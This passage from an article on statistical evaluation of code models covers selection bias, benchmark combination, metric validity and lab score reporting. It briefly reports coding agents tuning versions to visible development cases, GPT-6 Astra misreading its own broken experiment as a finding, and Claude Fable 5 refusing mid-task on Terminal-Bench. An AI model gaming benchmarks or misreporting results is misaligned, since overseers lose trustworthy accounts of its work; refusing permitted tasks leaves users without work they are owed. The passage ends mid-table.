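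Xu and colleagues put entries in the same tier if their ranges share at least one rank. The top tier has 13 entries when they use 80% ranges and 24 when they use 95% ranges. Because the size of the top tier depends heavily on the rule, a leaderboard should publish its rule, along with task-by-task results so that readers can test the pair of models they care about. A customer can reasonably choose within the top tier by price or speed, although the models in it are not necessarily equal.

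### Picking the best of many results

Suppose a developer runs a model ten times and publishes only the best score. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations, or 2.3 points, above the model's true average. The excess grows with the number of results to choose from:

| Results to choose from | Standard deviations above average | Points |
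|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.8 |

An equally good model would appear 2.3 points worse if its developer reported its average score. If both developers publish their best of ten scores, the bias cancels on average, but the gap between those scores has a larger standard error (1.2 points) than the gap between the averages (0.7 points).

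Checkpoints, prompts and training seeds can differ in quality, so choosing the highest-scoring one may bring a real improvement. Suppose the true scores of ten checkpoints have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the test noise also has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The winner will score about 3.3 points above the checkpoints' average, but half of that lead is noise, so its score should drop by about 1.6 points on a fresh test.

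Selecting a benchmark has a similar effect. If two equally good models, A and B, are tested on ten independent benchmarks, B has a 22% chance of being significantly ahead on at least one.

In the AgentSWE runs, a coding agent could submit up to five versions, and the benchmark kept the one with the best score on 10 to 50 development cases. Wang and colleagues found that the chosen versions gained an average of 13.1 points on those cases but only 1.8 on cases the coding agents had not seen. In 19 of the 25 runs, the chosen version led the runner-up by at most one solved case. Luck in the selection explains only part of the gap between the two gains, because in 14 runs the coding agent had also specialized its work to the kinds of cases it could see.

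Repeated tuning on the same data can remove nearly all of the measured error without reducing error on other data. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent searched for a way to predict a model's score on 107 computer-use tasks from only 32 of them, using results from six models to check its methods. Across 34 candidate methods, the error on those six models fell from 2.43 points to 0.01, while the error on a seventh rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

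*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* found that SWE-agent-LM-32B, which had extra training for work inside a scaffold, was better than the original model at writing methods for Django with the scaffold, but no better without it.

A public leaderboard selects a winner even if every developer submits only one result. Xu and colleagues picked the leader on half of a benchmark's tasks and scored it again on the other half. Averaged over 14 benchmarks, the first score was off by 2.4 points, and their correction reduced the error to 0.7 points. The error would be about 1.4 times smaller on the full benchmarks, which have twice as many tasks.

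The best-known case of private selection is from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested there before releasing Llama 4. If the variants had been equally good, the highest score would have been about two standard errors above that variant's true level, although some variants may have been better than others. The researchers propose that the organizers publish every submitted score and limit each company to testing about three variants at a time. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which submits its own models to the leaderboard.

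For a research paper, the simplest remedy is to choose the checkpoint or prompt on one set of tasks and report its score on another. The older model, A, also needs as many attempts as the newer model, B. If a developer tries twenty prompts for B and one for A, part of B's lead comes from the extra attempts.

### Combining several benchmarks

Averaging the scores from several benchmarks gives a small, noisy benchmark as much weight as a large one. Wang warns that the average of MMLU and HumanEval is probably less informative than MMLU alone. At a pass rate of 70%, the paired standard error is about 0.4 points on MMLU, 3.6 on HumanEval, and 1.8 on their average. If one model scores one point higher than another on both benchmarks, its lead is 2.6 standard errors on MMLU but 0.6 on the average. However, MMLU does not test coding, so its precision is of little use to someone choosing a code model.

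Wang suggests combining the z-scores instead, with zᵢ for the z-score on benchmark i and wᵢ for that benchmark's weight:

```
combined z = Σ wᵢzᵢ / √( Σ wᵢ² )
```

A weight of 1 for each benchmark makes all benchmarks count equally. Weighting each benchmark by the square root of its number of tasks makes each task count equally, which gives more power if all the tasks measure the same ability. Coding benchmarks often measure different abilities, so Wang recommends starting with equal weights and using other weights if the evaluator considers some benchmarks more important.

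Suppose A and B are two versions of one model, with pass rates near 70% and the same split between prediction noise and data noise as before. B leads A by one percentage point on five of six benchmarks and trails by one point on the smallest.

| Tasks | B's lead | z, one run each | z, four runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1 | −0.22 | −0.42 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| 300 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
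| 500 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.69 | 1.33 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.98 | 1.88 |
| Plain average of the gaps | 0.67 | 0.59 | 1.14 |
| Combined, equal weights | | 1.07 | 2.06 |
| Combined, equal weight per task | | 1.33 | 2.56 |

No single gap is significant in either column. With one run each, the combined result is not significant either, so five wins out of six are weak evidence. With four runs each, both combined z-scores are above 1.96 (p = 0.04 and 0.01), but the plain average still does not show a significant lead. An evaluator has to choose the weights before seeing the results, because trying several sets and keeping the best is another form of selection. The calculation also assumes that the benchmarks share no tasks, so it cannot be used to combine SWE-bench Verified with the full SWE-bench.

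### Whether B would lead on another benchmark

A combined z-score applies only to the benchmarks that went into it. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for checking whether B tends to lead across benchmarks in general. The test ranks the score gaps by absolute size, then compares the total rank of the gaps where B leads with the total rank of those where A leads. Each benchmark counts as one observation, however many tasks it has.

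As with the sign test, five wins out of five are not enough for significance. With six benchmarks, B must win all of them, because p is 0.0625 even if B's only loss is by the smallest gap. In the example, all the gaps are the same size, so the test reduces to counting wins, and p is 0.22. Lecture notes from the University of Auckland advise against rounding the gaps, because ties reduce the test's power.

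For three or more models, Demšar recommends the Friedman test, which ranks the models on each benchmark and compares their average ranks. If evaluators use the average ranks to compare two models, the result can depend on which other models are in the table. *Should we use the post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (2015) argues for tests that use only the two models' results, with a correction for the number of pairs, and argues that Bayesian tests are even better.

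A hierarchical model uses both the size of each benchmark and the variation between benchmarks. It treats B's true leads as draws from a distribution with an unknown mean and a standard deviation τ. The estimate for each benchmark is a compromise between its own result and the mean:

```
estimate = s × observed lead + (1 − s) × mean lead
s        = τ² / (τ² + standard error²)
```

Suppose τ is one point in the example with four runs. The estimated mean lead is 0.9 points. On the smallest benchmark, where the standard error is 2.4 points, s is only 0.15, so B's estimated lead changes from −1.0 to 0.6. On the largest, the estimate stays near 1.0.

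The 95% interval for the mean lead runs from −0.3 to 2.1 points, so B may not be better on average across benchmarks of this kind. If τ is zero, the model gives the same z-score, 2.56, as weighting every task equally. Six benchmarks are too few to estimate τ well, so an evaluator should report how much the conclusion depends on τ.

### Whether corrections hide real gains

Corrections make small gains harder to detect. With one run per model on 500 tasks, the power to detect a true one-point gap falls from 8% for a single test to about 0.3% after a Bonferroni correction for 45 tests. Chandrahas's three MMLU gaps that were not significant after correction may well be real, since each had an uncorrected p-value of about 0.02 or 0.03.

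The choice of family can also seem arbitrary. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a study of a benchmark for flattery in language models, reports one result that is significant after Holm's correction in a family of primary tests but is not when the family includes every comparison in the paper. The study uses the narrower family, arguing that repeating a test should not count against the original result. That is reasonable, but readers need to know whether the researchers chose the family before they saw the p-values.

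Still, the size of the benchmark is the main obstacle to detecting a one-point gain, since power is only 8% before any correction. A developer needs no correction for a single planned comparison, and only a third more tasks for three. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026), a study of language models for time series, named ten comparisons as its primary family, and all ten remained significant after Holm's correction. It reported the other comparisons with ordinary confidence intervals. A correction does not prevent researchers from reporting a small gain on a code benchmark in the same way.

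Testing promising results again on new tasks can remove most false positives without a strict correction. In the earlier example, a lab's 95 significant results were 50 real improvements and 45 false positives. If the lab tests all 95 again with the same 50% power, about 25 of the real improvements will be significant again, but only about one of the false positives will be significant in the same direction. The share of false positives among the significant results falls from 47% to about 4%. The retest also misses half of the 50 real improvements, so the lab may want to use more tasks or more runs the second time.

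## Whether a higher score means better code

A retest on new tasks can show that B's lead over A was not luck, but not that B writes better code, because a score that rewards the wrong thing will also reward it on the new tasks. To check whether higher scores go with better code, researchers need a second measure of quality, and they have mostly used programmers' judgement.

Evtikhiev and Sokolov describe a wrong answer that has a BLEU score of 48. The task was to concatenate a list of strings, and an early model answered `set(['a','b','b'])`, which does not concatenate the strings. A model that gave only answers like this would score about as well as one that solved half its tasks perfectly and got zero on the rest.

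### Where the two-point rule came from

Two early thresholds for small score gaps come from code summarization, in which a model writes a short English description of existing code. In *Reassessing Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Code Summarization Tasks*, Roy, Fakhoury and Arnaoudova (2021) had five models summarize 383 Java snippets, and human annotators rated the quality of each summary from 0 to 100. Gaps under 1.5 points were not statistically significant on any of the automatic scores tested. Gaps under two points did not reliably reflect the annotators' ratings. For gaps of two to five points, ChrF and another score, METEOR, were highly reliable, but BLEU was not.

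A test set with more snippets would lower the 1.5-point threshold, which is based only on the scores, but not necessarily the two-point threshold, which is based on comparing the scores with human ratings.

Later researchers have used the same ratings to look for better measures. *Evaluating Code Summarization Techniques* (2023) tested a score that compares a summary with the code instead of with a reference summary. *Simple and Effective Baselines for Code Summarisation Evaluation* (2025) asks a language model for a rating. The older scores are still in use, sometimes with a human check. *PassSum* (2026) reports BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L, and also had five graduate students evaluate its summaries and those of the strongest competing method on 200 samples.

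### Six scores for generated code

In 2022, Evtikhiev and Sokolov applied Roy and colleagues' approach to code generation. They tested BLEU, ChrF, CodeBLEU, ROUGE-L, METEOR and RUBY. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of tokens that appears in the same order in both the candidate and the reference, even if other tokens come in between. METEOR combines precision and recall for single words and penalizes differences in word order. RUBY compares graphs of how the parts of each program depend on one another, or uses syntax trees or plain text instead when it can't build the graphs.

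Their larger dataset, CoNaLa, consists of Python questions from Stack Overflow, most with one-line solutions. Five models answered 472 test questions. Sixteen programmers (twelve, according to the paper's introduction) graded the answers without knowing where they came from. A grade of 0 meant the answer was irrelevant, 2 that it was useful but needed significant changes, and 4 that it solved the problem. Each answer received about 4.5 grades, which an algorithm combined into one. The table shows all results on a scale from 0 to 100. The model TranX generates a syntax tree and converts it to code, and reranking chooses among its best few candidates.

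| Score | Baseline | TranX | TranX, more training data | The same, with reranking | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 12.4 | 28.6 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 33.0 |
| ROUGE-L | 36.5 | 49.2 | 51.5 | 52.8 | 56.5 |
| ChrF | 17.5 | 28.3 | 31.1 | 32.7 | 42.8 |
| METEOR | 28.4 | 44.0 | 46.6 | 48.3 | 50.7 |
| RUBY | 43.3 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 46.3 | 57.7 |
| CodeBLEU | 31.0 | 33.0 | 34.1 | 34.3 | 46.6 |
| Programmers | 8.7 | 26.7 | 35.2 | 40.1 | 59.9 |

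The programmers' grades rise from left to right, and every difference between them is significant. The reranked TranX scores 0.1 BLEU points higher than Codex, but the programmers graded it 20 points lower. One likely reason is that correct code in a different style gets a low BLEU score, and TranX learned CoNaLa's style by training on its solutions, whereas Codex was given only three examples.

Two BLEU gaps of about the same size had opposite significance test results. Reranking raised TranX's score by 1.7 points, which was significant, and raised the programmers' grade by 5 points. Codex scored 1.6 points higher than TranX without reranking, which was not significant, although the programmers graded Codex 25 points higher. Reranking probably left many of TranX's answers unchanged, which would make the chance error in the first gap smaller. The test was right about the scores in both cases,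 but its results don't show which improvement was larger.

The five models form ten pairs. ChrF, ROUGE-L and METEOR agreed with the programmers' judgments on all ten, BLEU on eight, and CodeBLEU and RUBY on seven. Ten pairs are too few to establish a threshold. Even if they were independent, the 95% Wilson interval for BLEU's disagreement rate would run from 6% to 51%, and agreement on all ten would still be compatible with a disagreement rate of 28%.

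### How often small gaps were significant

To get more pairs, Evtikhiev and Sokolov created synthetic models, as Roy and colleagues had done. They took one model's answers, replaced the worst-graded 1% with the best-graded answers any model gave to the same questions, and treated the result as a new model. They repeated this with 3%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% of the answers, and made worse models by replacing good answers with bad ones. Their counts for CoNaLa cover 3,321 pairs.

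For Hearthstone, the set of 66 game cards, the researchers could obtain only two models, NL2Code and GCNN. They left out Codex because it reproduced the reference solutions, evidently from its training data. Four programmers graded every answer. Adding synthetic versions of the models brought the number of model pairs to 435.

They ran a paired bootstrap with 1,000 draws for every pair and every score. Each cell gives the number of significant gaps, then the number of nonsignificant ones.

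| Score | CoNaLa, under 2 points | CoNaLa, 2 to 5 | Hearthstone, under 2 | Hearthstone, 2 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 192 / 398 | 732 / 42 | 46 / 147 | 98 / 16 |
| ROUGE-L | 252 / 296 | 736 / 0 | 125 / 173 | 137 / 0 |
| ChrF | 253 / 212 | 633 / 1 | 161 / 167 | 99 / 0 |
| METEOR | 195 / 324 | 699 / 7 | 43 / 177 | 159 / 8 |
| RUBY | 235 / 437 | 828 / 9 | 136 / 237 | 62 / 0 |
| CodeBLEU | 382 / 474 | 895 / 6 | 53 / 345 | 24 / 13 |

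All larger gaps were significant. The published CoNaLa table lists 8 ChrF gaps and 48 METEOR gaps above ten points as not significant, but these are almost certainly copying errors, because the same two numbers appear in the Hearthstone table and every CoNaLa row adds up to 3,321 without them.

Evtikhiev and Sokolov conclude that nobody should call a gap of less than two points significant without testing it. The counts support this, but they don't show that such gaps are just noise. On CoNaLa, a third of the BLEU gaps under two points were significant, as were more than half of the ChrF gaps.

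The researchers set the BLEU threshold at five points on CoNaLa and four on Hearthstone. They required at least 95% of the gaps in a size range to be significant. On CoNaLa, the range from two to five points narrowly missed this requirement because 42 gaps were not significant. If there had been 38, the threshold would have been two points. The thresholds also depend on the boundaries between ranges, which the researchers chose so that each range held a similar number of pairs. On CoNaLa, these boundaries allowed only thresholds of two, five or ten points.

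### How often significant gaps matched the programmers' judgement

Next, they ran the same test on the programmers' grades and checked whether it agreed with the test on the scores. For CoNaLa, the table shows the share of pairs on which the two tests disagreed. The first four columns include only pairs with a significant gap in the automatic score.

| Score | Under 2 points | 2 to 5 | 5 to 10 | 10 or more | Not significant |
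|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 2.7% | 15.1% | 12.0% | 0.6% | 85.5% |
| ROUGE-L | 6.7% | 12.0% | 3.7% | 0% | 72.0% |
| ChrF | 5.2% | 16.2% | 2.8% | 0% | 64.7% |
| METEOR | 4.7% | 14.8% | 9.3% | 0% | 81.5% |
| RUBY | 6.6% | 21.0% | 4.7% | 0% | 85.9% |
| CodeBLEU | 6.0% | 9.4% | 5.8% | 0% | 80.9% |

Evtikhiev and Sokolov recommend that a model lead by at least five points on CoNaLa before anyone claims with 95% certainty that programmers would prefer it. Even that threshold is too low for three of the six scores, because more than 5% of the significant gaps between five and ten points in BLEU, METEOR and CodeBLEU did not match the programmers' judgments.

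For Hearthstone, they recommend two points.

| Score | Under 1 point | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 | 4 or more | Not significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 3.7% | 0% | 24.4% | 27.3% | 81.9% |
| ROUGE-L | 1.6% | 7.7% | 0% | no pairs | 50.3% |
| ChrF | 1.4% | 27.2% | 0% | 0% | 59.5% |
| METEOR | 5.9% | 0% | 18.9% | 22.9% | 74.6% |
| RUBY | 2.6% | 4.5% | 3.0% | no pairs | 62.7% |
| CodeBLEU | 15.2% | 0% | 0% | no pairs | 75.0% |

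The two-point threshold works for four of the scores, although CodeBLEU had only 24 significant gaps above it. It fails for METEOR and for BLEU, the usual score on this dataset. Of the 226 significant BLEU gaps above two points, about 59 did not match the programmers' judgement.

### Why the pairs are weaker evidence than they seem

The pairs are not independent, so the percentages are less precise than they would be with thousands of independent pairs. A model and its 1% version share 99% of their answers. All 435 Hearthstone pairs come from two sets of 66 answers, and roughly half of those pairs compare a version of NL2Code with a version of GCNN. NL2Code's 5.3-point lead in BLEU was significant, but its 2.7-point lead in the programmers' grades was not. Most of the 59 mismatches probably repeat this disagreement.

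Not every mismatch means that the score was wrong. Evtikhiev and Sokolov count two models as equivalent if the programmers' grades do not differ significantly, but with 66 snippets, the grades may be too noisy to confirm a real difference. Their tables don't separate these cases from the more serious ones, in which the programmers preferred the model with the lower score.

The high rates in the last column also come partly from the method. Replacing 1% of the answers on CoNaLa changes about five of them, all for the better according to the same programmers' grades that later serve as the test. A bootstrap draw shows no improvement only if it misses all five, which happens less than 1% of the time. The grades therefore almost always show a significant difference, and the score is counted as wrong whenever it does not. A sign test would not count five wins out of five as significant.

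Oddly, significant BLEU gaps under two points matched the programmers' judgement better than gaps of two to five points. Evtikhiev and Sokolov explain that most errors on small gaps end up in the "not significant" column. If they combine the columns and sort all pairs by gap size alone, the smallest gaps have the most errors.

The synthetic models may be another reason. A small gap is usually significant only if the two models share most of their answers, because then the difference between their scores varies little by chance. Such pairs are mostly two versions of the same model, one of which has had some answers replaced with better-graded ones, so the programmers prefer it by design. Larger gaps more often involve two different original models, such as TranX and Codex, whose styles affect their BLEU scores regardless of the quality of their code.

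### Whether to dismiss significant gaps under two points

Evtikhiev and Sokolov advise against claiming that one model is better when the gap is under two points, "even if the difference is statistically significant". Their data do not support applying this advice to significant differences. On CoNaLa, for all six metrics, disagreement with the programmers was less common on significant gaps under two points than on those between two and five. For BLEU and METEOR, the disagreement rate on significant gaps under two points was below the 5% they treat as acceptable. In the reranking comparison, which involved two real models, the programmers agreed that the model with a significant lead of 1.7 points was better.

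A non-significant gap is no reason to call two models equal. When two models' BLEU scores did not differ significantly, the programmers' grades usually did. The method inflates how often this happens, but BLEU also failed to detect a real difference of 20 points between Codex and the reranked TranX.

This doesn't make small but statistically significant gaps reliable in general. If the agreement comes mainly from pairs that share most of their answers, it may hold for two versions of one model but not for two different models. Three of the ten original pairs on CoNaLa compare versions of TranX, which leaves seven pairs of different models, and Hearthstone adds one. In the three pairs that compare Codex with a version of TranX, the BLEU scores differed by at most 4.5 points, but the programmers rated Codex 20 to 33 points higher. Checking how similar the models are and whether one has learned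 the style of the reference solutions seems more useful than a rule based on the size of the gap.

The study has other limits, most of which Evtikhiev and Sokolov acknowledge. Both datasets are in Python, and the Hearthstone classes all have nearly the same structure. The researchers trained GCNN for only 30 rounds instead of the default 1,000, so it was probably weaker than it should have been. They had about four grades per answer, while earlier research on translation recommends at least 15 for a stable judgement of a single answer. The models are several generations old. The two- and five-point thresholds are best read as describing these two datasets.

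### Whether the thresholds apply to pass rates

The thresholds for significance do not apply to pass rates, because the gap needed depends on the number of tasks and runs and on how often the two models disagree.

The thresholds for agreement with programmers don't carry over to tests either, because tests are inaccurate in different ways. A good test accepts correct code in any style, but tests can miss bugs, and they don't measure whether other programmers can read and maintain the code. They also give no credit for code that is almost correct. Evtikhiev and Sokolov give the example of two failed answers to a request to remove the `None` values from a dictionary. One is close to correct, while the other returns only a list of the dictionary's values. Both score zero, although a programmer could fix the first much more quickly. Two models with the same pass rate can therefore differ in how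 useful their failed answers are.

According to OpenAI, its audits found overly strict tests because a project's programmers write tests to check one particular change, not to define what any correct solution must do.

### Code that passes tests but not review

METR (2026) studied how often test results match the decisions of maintainers, the people who run a software project. Four maintainers from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They did not know whether a human or a model had written each change, or which model. They either accepted the change, as if merging it into the project, or asked for revisions and gave a reason.

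The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human solutions and accepted only 68%, although the projects had previously accepted all of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so that 100% means maintainers accepted a model's solutions as often as the human ones. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests. The adjusted acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the difference was 34.9 points.

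Some of the rejected changes had poor style or did not follow the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or did not solve the problem, even though they had passed every test, so taste explains only part of the result. The maintainers rated about 85% of the human solutions as at least 80% of the way to an acceptable change, so many of the human solutions they rejected were nearly good enough. When METR counted any change more than 80% of the way there as a success, the gap between the test pass rate and the maintainers' approval rate stayed about the same.

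The 68% is based on 47 solutions and has a 95% Wilson interval of 54% to 80%, so an unadjusted acceptance rate of 34% could correspond to anything from 43% to 63% of the human standard. METR's intervals leave out this uncertainty, but it affects all the models equally, so it does not change their order.

Similarly, if maintainers rejected the same share of every model's passing solutions, the model with the higher pass rate would also have more accepted solutions. For a comparison between models, what matters is whether that share differs:

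```
accepted solutions = pass rate × share of passing solutions that maintainers accept
```

Suppose model A passes the tests on 63% of tasks and model B on 64%. If maintainers accept half of A's passing solutions, A has an acceptable solution for 31.5% of tasks. B falls behind if maintainers accept less than 49.2% of its passing solutions, so a difference of less than one point in the acceptance share can cancel a one-point lead. With about 60 passing solutions per model, as in METR's study, the standard error of each model's acceptance share is about 6.5 points.

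In METR's data, GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 tasks and Claude Opus 4 on 60, a gap of about one point, but METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of the Claude models. METR also estimated how long a human would need for tasks that each model has a 50% chance of completing. The estimates were 39 minutes for GPT-5 and 35 for Claude Opus 4 when based on the tests, but 2 minutes for GPT-5 and 4 for Claude Opus 4 when based on the maintainers' decisions. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, so they don't establish that Claude Opus 4 was better. Still, a one-task lead in the tests gave no reason to prefer GPT-5.

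It is less clear whether the maintainers' acceptance rate has risen as fast as the test pass rate with newer models. The acceptance rate rose more slowly by 9.6 points a year, but this difference has a standard error of 5.5 points and is not significant at the 0.05 level. When METR included only models that were the best at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

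The gap between test results and maintainers' judgments also varied by project, from 18 points for the machine learning library scikit-learn to 43 for the testing tool pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so it is impossible to tell from the data whether its larger gap reflects the project's standards or that reviewer's own strictness.

METR counted every solution that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject. In a check of failed solutions to 27 issues, it found one issue where the tests had rejected valid work. That is 4%, and correcting for it hardly changed METR's results. However, the Wilson interval extends to 18%, and METR did not choose these solutions at random. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, which found many tests that were too strict, suggests that the true share could be higher.

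METR does not conclude that models cannot write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after review. Better instructions might remove many of the style problems, and newer models may do better. METR also says its results are no reason to stop using benchmarks to compare models.

Human review can reveal large differences between models, but using it to confirm a small one would be far too expensive. If maintainers accept about 32% of each model's solutions, detecting a one-point gap with 80% power would take about 17,000 tasks, by the formula used for pass rates.

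### Real work beyond a benchmark index

A model can lead on benchmarks and still not do work that an employer would accept. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. All six fell short of the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number.

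In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), each task has a list of requirements that a human employee's work would have to meet, and the score is the share that the model's work meets. Only a score of 100% means that the model could take over the task. In an earlier round in October, the two leaders, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both scored 65%. They may have met the easier requirements, so this score does not mean that 65% of the job is done. An employee's work with the same score would go back for revision.

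In one of the October tasks, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The program ran, so it could have passed a test that checked only for working code, even though GPT-6 Astra drew the wrong conclusion from the output.

The tie at 65% does not show that the two leaders were equally good at this work. The October round had only 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If one model's lead over another varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, for example, the average lead would have to be at least about 13 points to be statistically significant.

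The scores also cover much more than coding. Epoch AI's tasks include graphic design and research planning. In October, the models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. Two models with the same average score could therefore differ in how well they program.

Models can rank differently on different kinds of work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design, but calls it "bad at software engineering". If the tasks are spread evenly, each field has about 19. With pass/fail scoring and one run per model, a gap between two models on 19 tasks would have to be about 30 points to be detected reliably, so the ranking within a single field is much less certain than the overall ranking.

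## How small improvements are reported

To check whether a small lead is real, readers need to know how many tasks and runs the scores are based on and how the evaluators ran the models. Papers on code models have often left some of this out. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) examined 76 papers on code generation from January 2022 to July 2023. Only 27 mentioned that results can vary from run to run, and only 16 of those took this into account in their experiments. Fixing the random seed seems to have counted, so fewer than 16 papers may have reported error bars.

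Machine translation had the same problem earlier. In *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), Marie, Fujita and Rubino annotated 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 and found that a growing share relied only on differences in BLEU, with no significance test or human evaluation, although Koehn had published the paired bootstrap test in 2004. A 2018 survey by Dror and colleagues, cited by Chandrahas, found that papers in a leading language processing conference and journal routinely ignored or misapplied significance tests.

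Practice may have improved since 2023. Many of the 2026 papers discussed in earlier sections report paired tests or intervals, but they are not a random sample. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 640 papers, but the types of problem it covers, such as data, documentation and versioning, mostly concern whether other researchers can reproduce a study.

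Reporting results from a single run is still common, especially for coding agents. The original SWE-bench evaluation used one generated code change per task, according to *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026). Bjarnason and colleagues describe a single run as standard practice in papers, model releases and leaderboards, and say that papers too rarely state how many runs a pass@1 score is based on.

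*SWE-GPU-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks for graphics processors, reports one run per configuration without error bars because repeated agent runs are expensive. It warns readers against relying on small differences. But cost is a poor reason to leave out error bars, because one run is enough to calculate an interval that covers both prediction noise and data noise.

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends repeating experiments, reporting measures such as confidence intervals, and comparing models using statistical tests with effect sizes. The checklist filled in for *SWE-GPU-Bench* includes questions about which sources of variation the error bars cover and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error.

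### What laboratories publish

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists DeepSWE scores of 74.1 for GPT-6 Astra, 73.8 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 73.7 for Claude Opus 5. The table gives no intervals or numbers of runs. If this version of DeepSWE still has 113 tasks, a 0.3-point lead is about a third of a task. A single run on 113 tasks could not produce any of the three scores, so they are probably averages. With one run per model, the standard error of the gap would be about 4.1 points by Wang's rule. Even with unlimited runs, about 1.8 points of data noise would remain, under the earlier assumptions for two different models.

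Two of these models appear in the opposite order in Google's launch table for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Vellum's *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained* reproduces.

| Model | DeepSWE score in OpenAI's table | DeepSWE score in Google's table |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.8 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.7 | 72.7 |

OpenAI also notes that its scores are "the maximum at any effort". The effort settings differ in quality, so the maximum may be the score at the best setting, but choosing the highest score also favors lucky results. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra scored 53.5, 53.4 and 53.3 on the FrontierCode benchmark, where OpenAI gave its own model an extra instruction to write clean code that a project could merge. OpenAI says it did not optimize the instruction for the test, but the instruction could easily have changed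 the score by more than the 0.2 points between the three models.

Google explains its scores in more detail in some reports than in others. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) lists 43.6 for its model on FrontierCode and 42.7 for Claude Sonnet 5, with no interval beside either score. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, Google states that its SWE-Bench Pro scores are averages of five runs in an internal version of its own scaffold. It took competitors' Terminal-Bench scores from the public leaderboard, using only results from the benchmark's default scaffold.

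According to Digital Applied (2026), most scores in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are averages of five trials at maximum effort, and Anthropic copied competitors' scores from the competitors' own reports instead of rerunning their models. In 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts on Terminal-Bench, the model's safeguards triggered a refusal partway through the task and the older Claude Opus 4.8 took over, so the published score partly reflects Opus 4.8's performance.

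How evaluators score attempts that had help from other models can change a result by far more than a one-point lead. In Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the model scored 85.02% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with help from other Claude models, but 79.03% when the evaluators counted every assisted attempt as a failure.

A laboratory that has already run a benchmark five times can publish a confidence interval with almost no extra work. When it doesn't, readers tend to treat differences of a few tenths of a point as real. Vellum describes a score of 89.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, against 89.1 for the closest competitor, as "the single most consequential number in the launch", although the lead is equivalent to about a quarter of one task.

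### What the error bars on a leaderboard cover

R&D World (2026) compiled results from the laboratories' own documents, in which Claude Fable 5 leads GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by 84.3 to 83.4. On the benchmark's leaderboard, now archived, the same models are in second and third place, with scores of 83.8 ± 2.3 and 83.2 ± 2.2.

The leaderboard page does not define the ±. Epoch AI notes that Terminal-Bench scores are generally averages over repeated runs, and Wang reports that the benchmark's confidence intervals cover only prediction noise. The numbers fit this description, since prediction noise alone would give a 95% interval of about 2.4 points either side of 83.8 with five runs of 89 tasks.

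Meta's 2024 Llama 3 report used the pass/fail formula for a single model's score. For a score of 83.8% on 89 tasks, this formula gives a margin of ±7.7 points, more than three times the margin on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard. The leaderboard's margin estimates how much a model's average might change if someone reran it on the same 89 tasks, while the formula estimates how much the score from one run might change on a new set of similar tasks.

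Wang argues that Terminal-Bench's intervals are too narrow to support a claim about ability because they leave out data noise. Llama 3's intervals are unpaired, which Wang says makes them too wide for comparing two models. Wang adds that the Llama 3 intervals provide no new information, since anyone can calculate them from the score and the number of tasks.

Neither is an interval for the gap between two models. If the leaderboard's ± values are 95% intervals for prediction noise, a reader can combine them:

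```
interval for the gap = gap ± √( 2.3² + 2.2² ) = 0.6 ± 3.2
```

The table shows the result for this pair and two others from the same leaderboard. The last column also includes data noise, again assuming its standard error is half that of prediction noise in a single run.

| Comparison | Gap | Same 89 tasks | Other tasks of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
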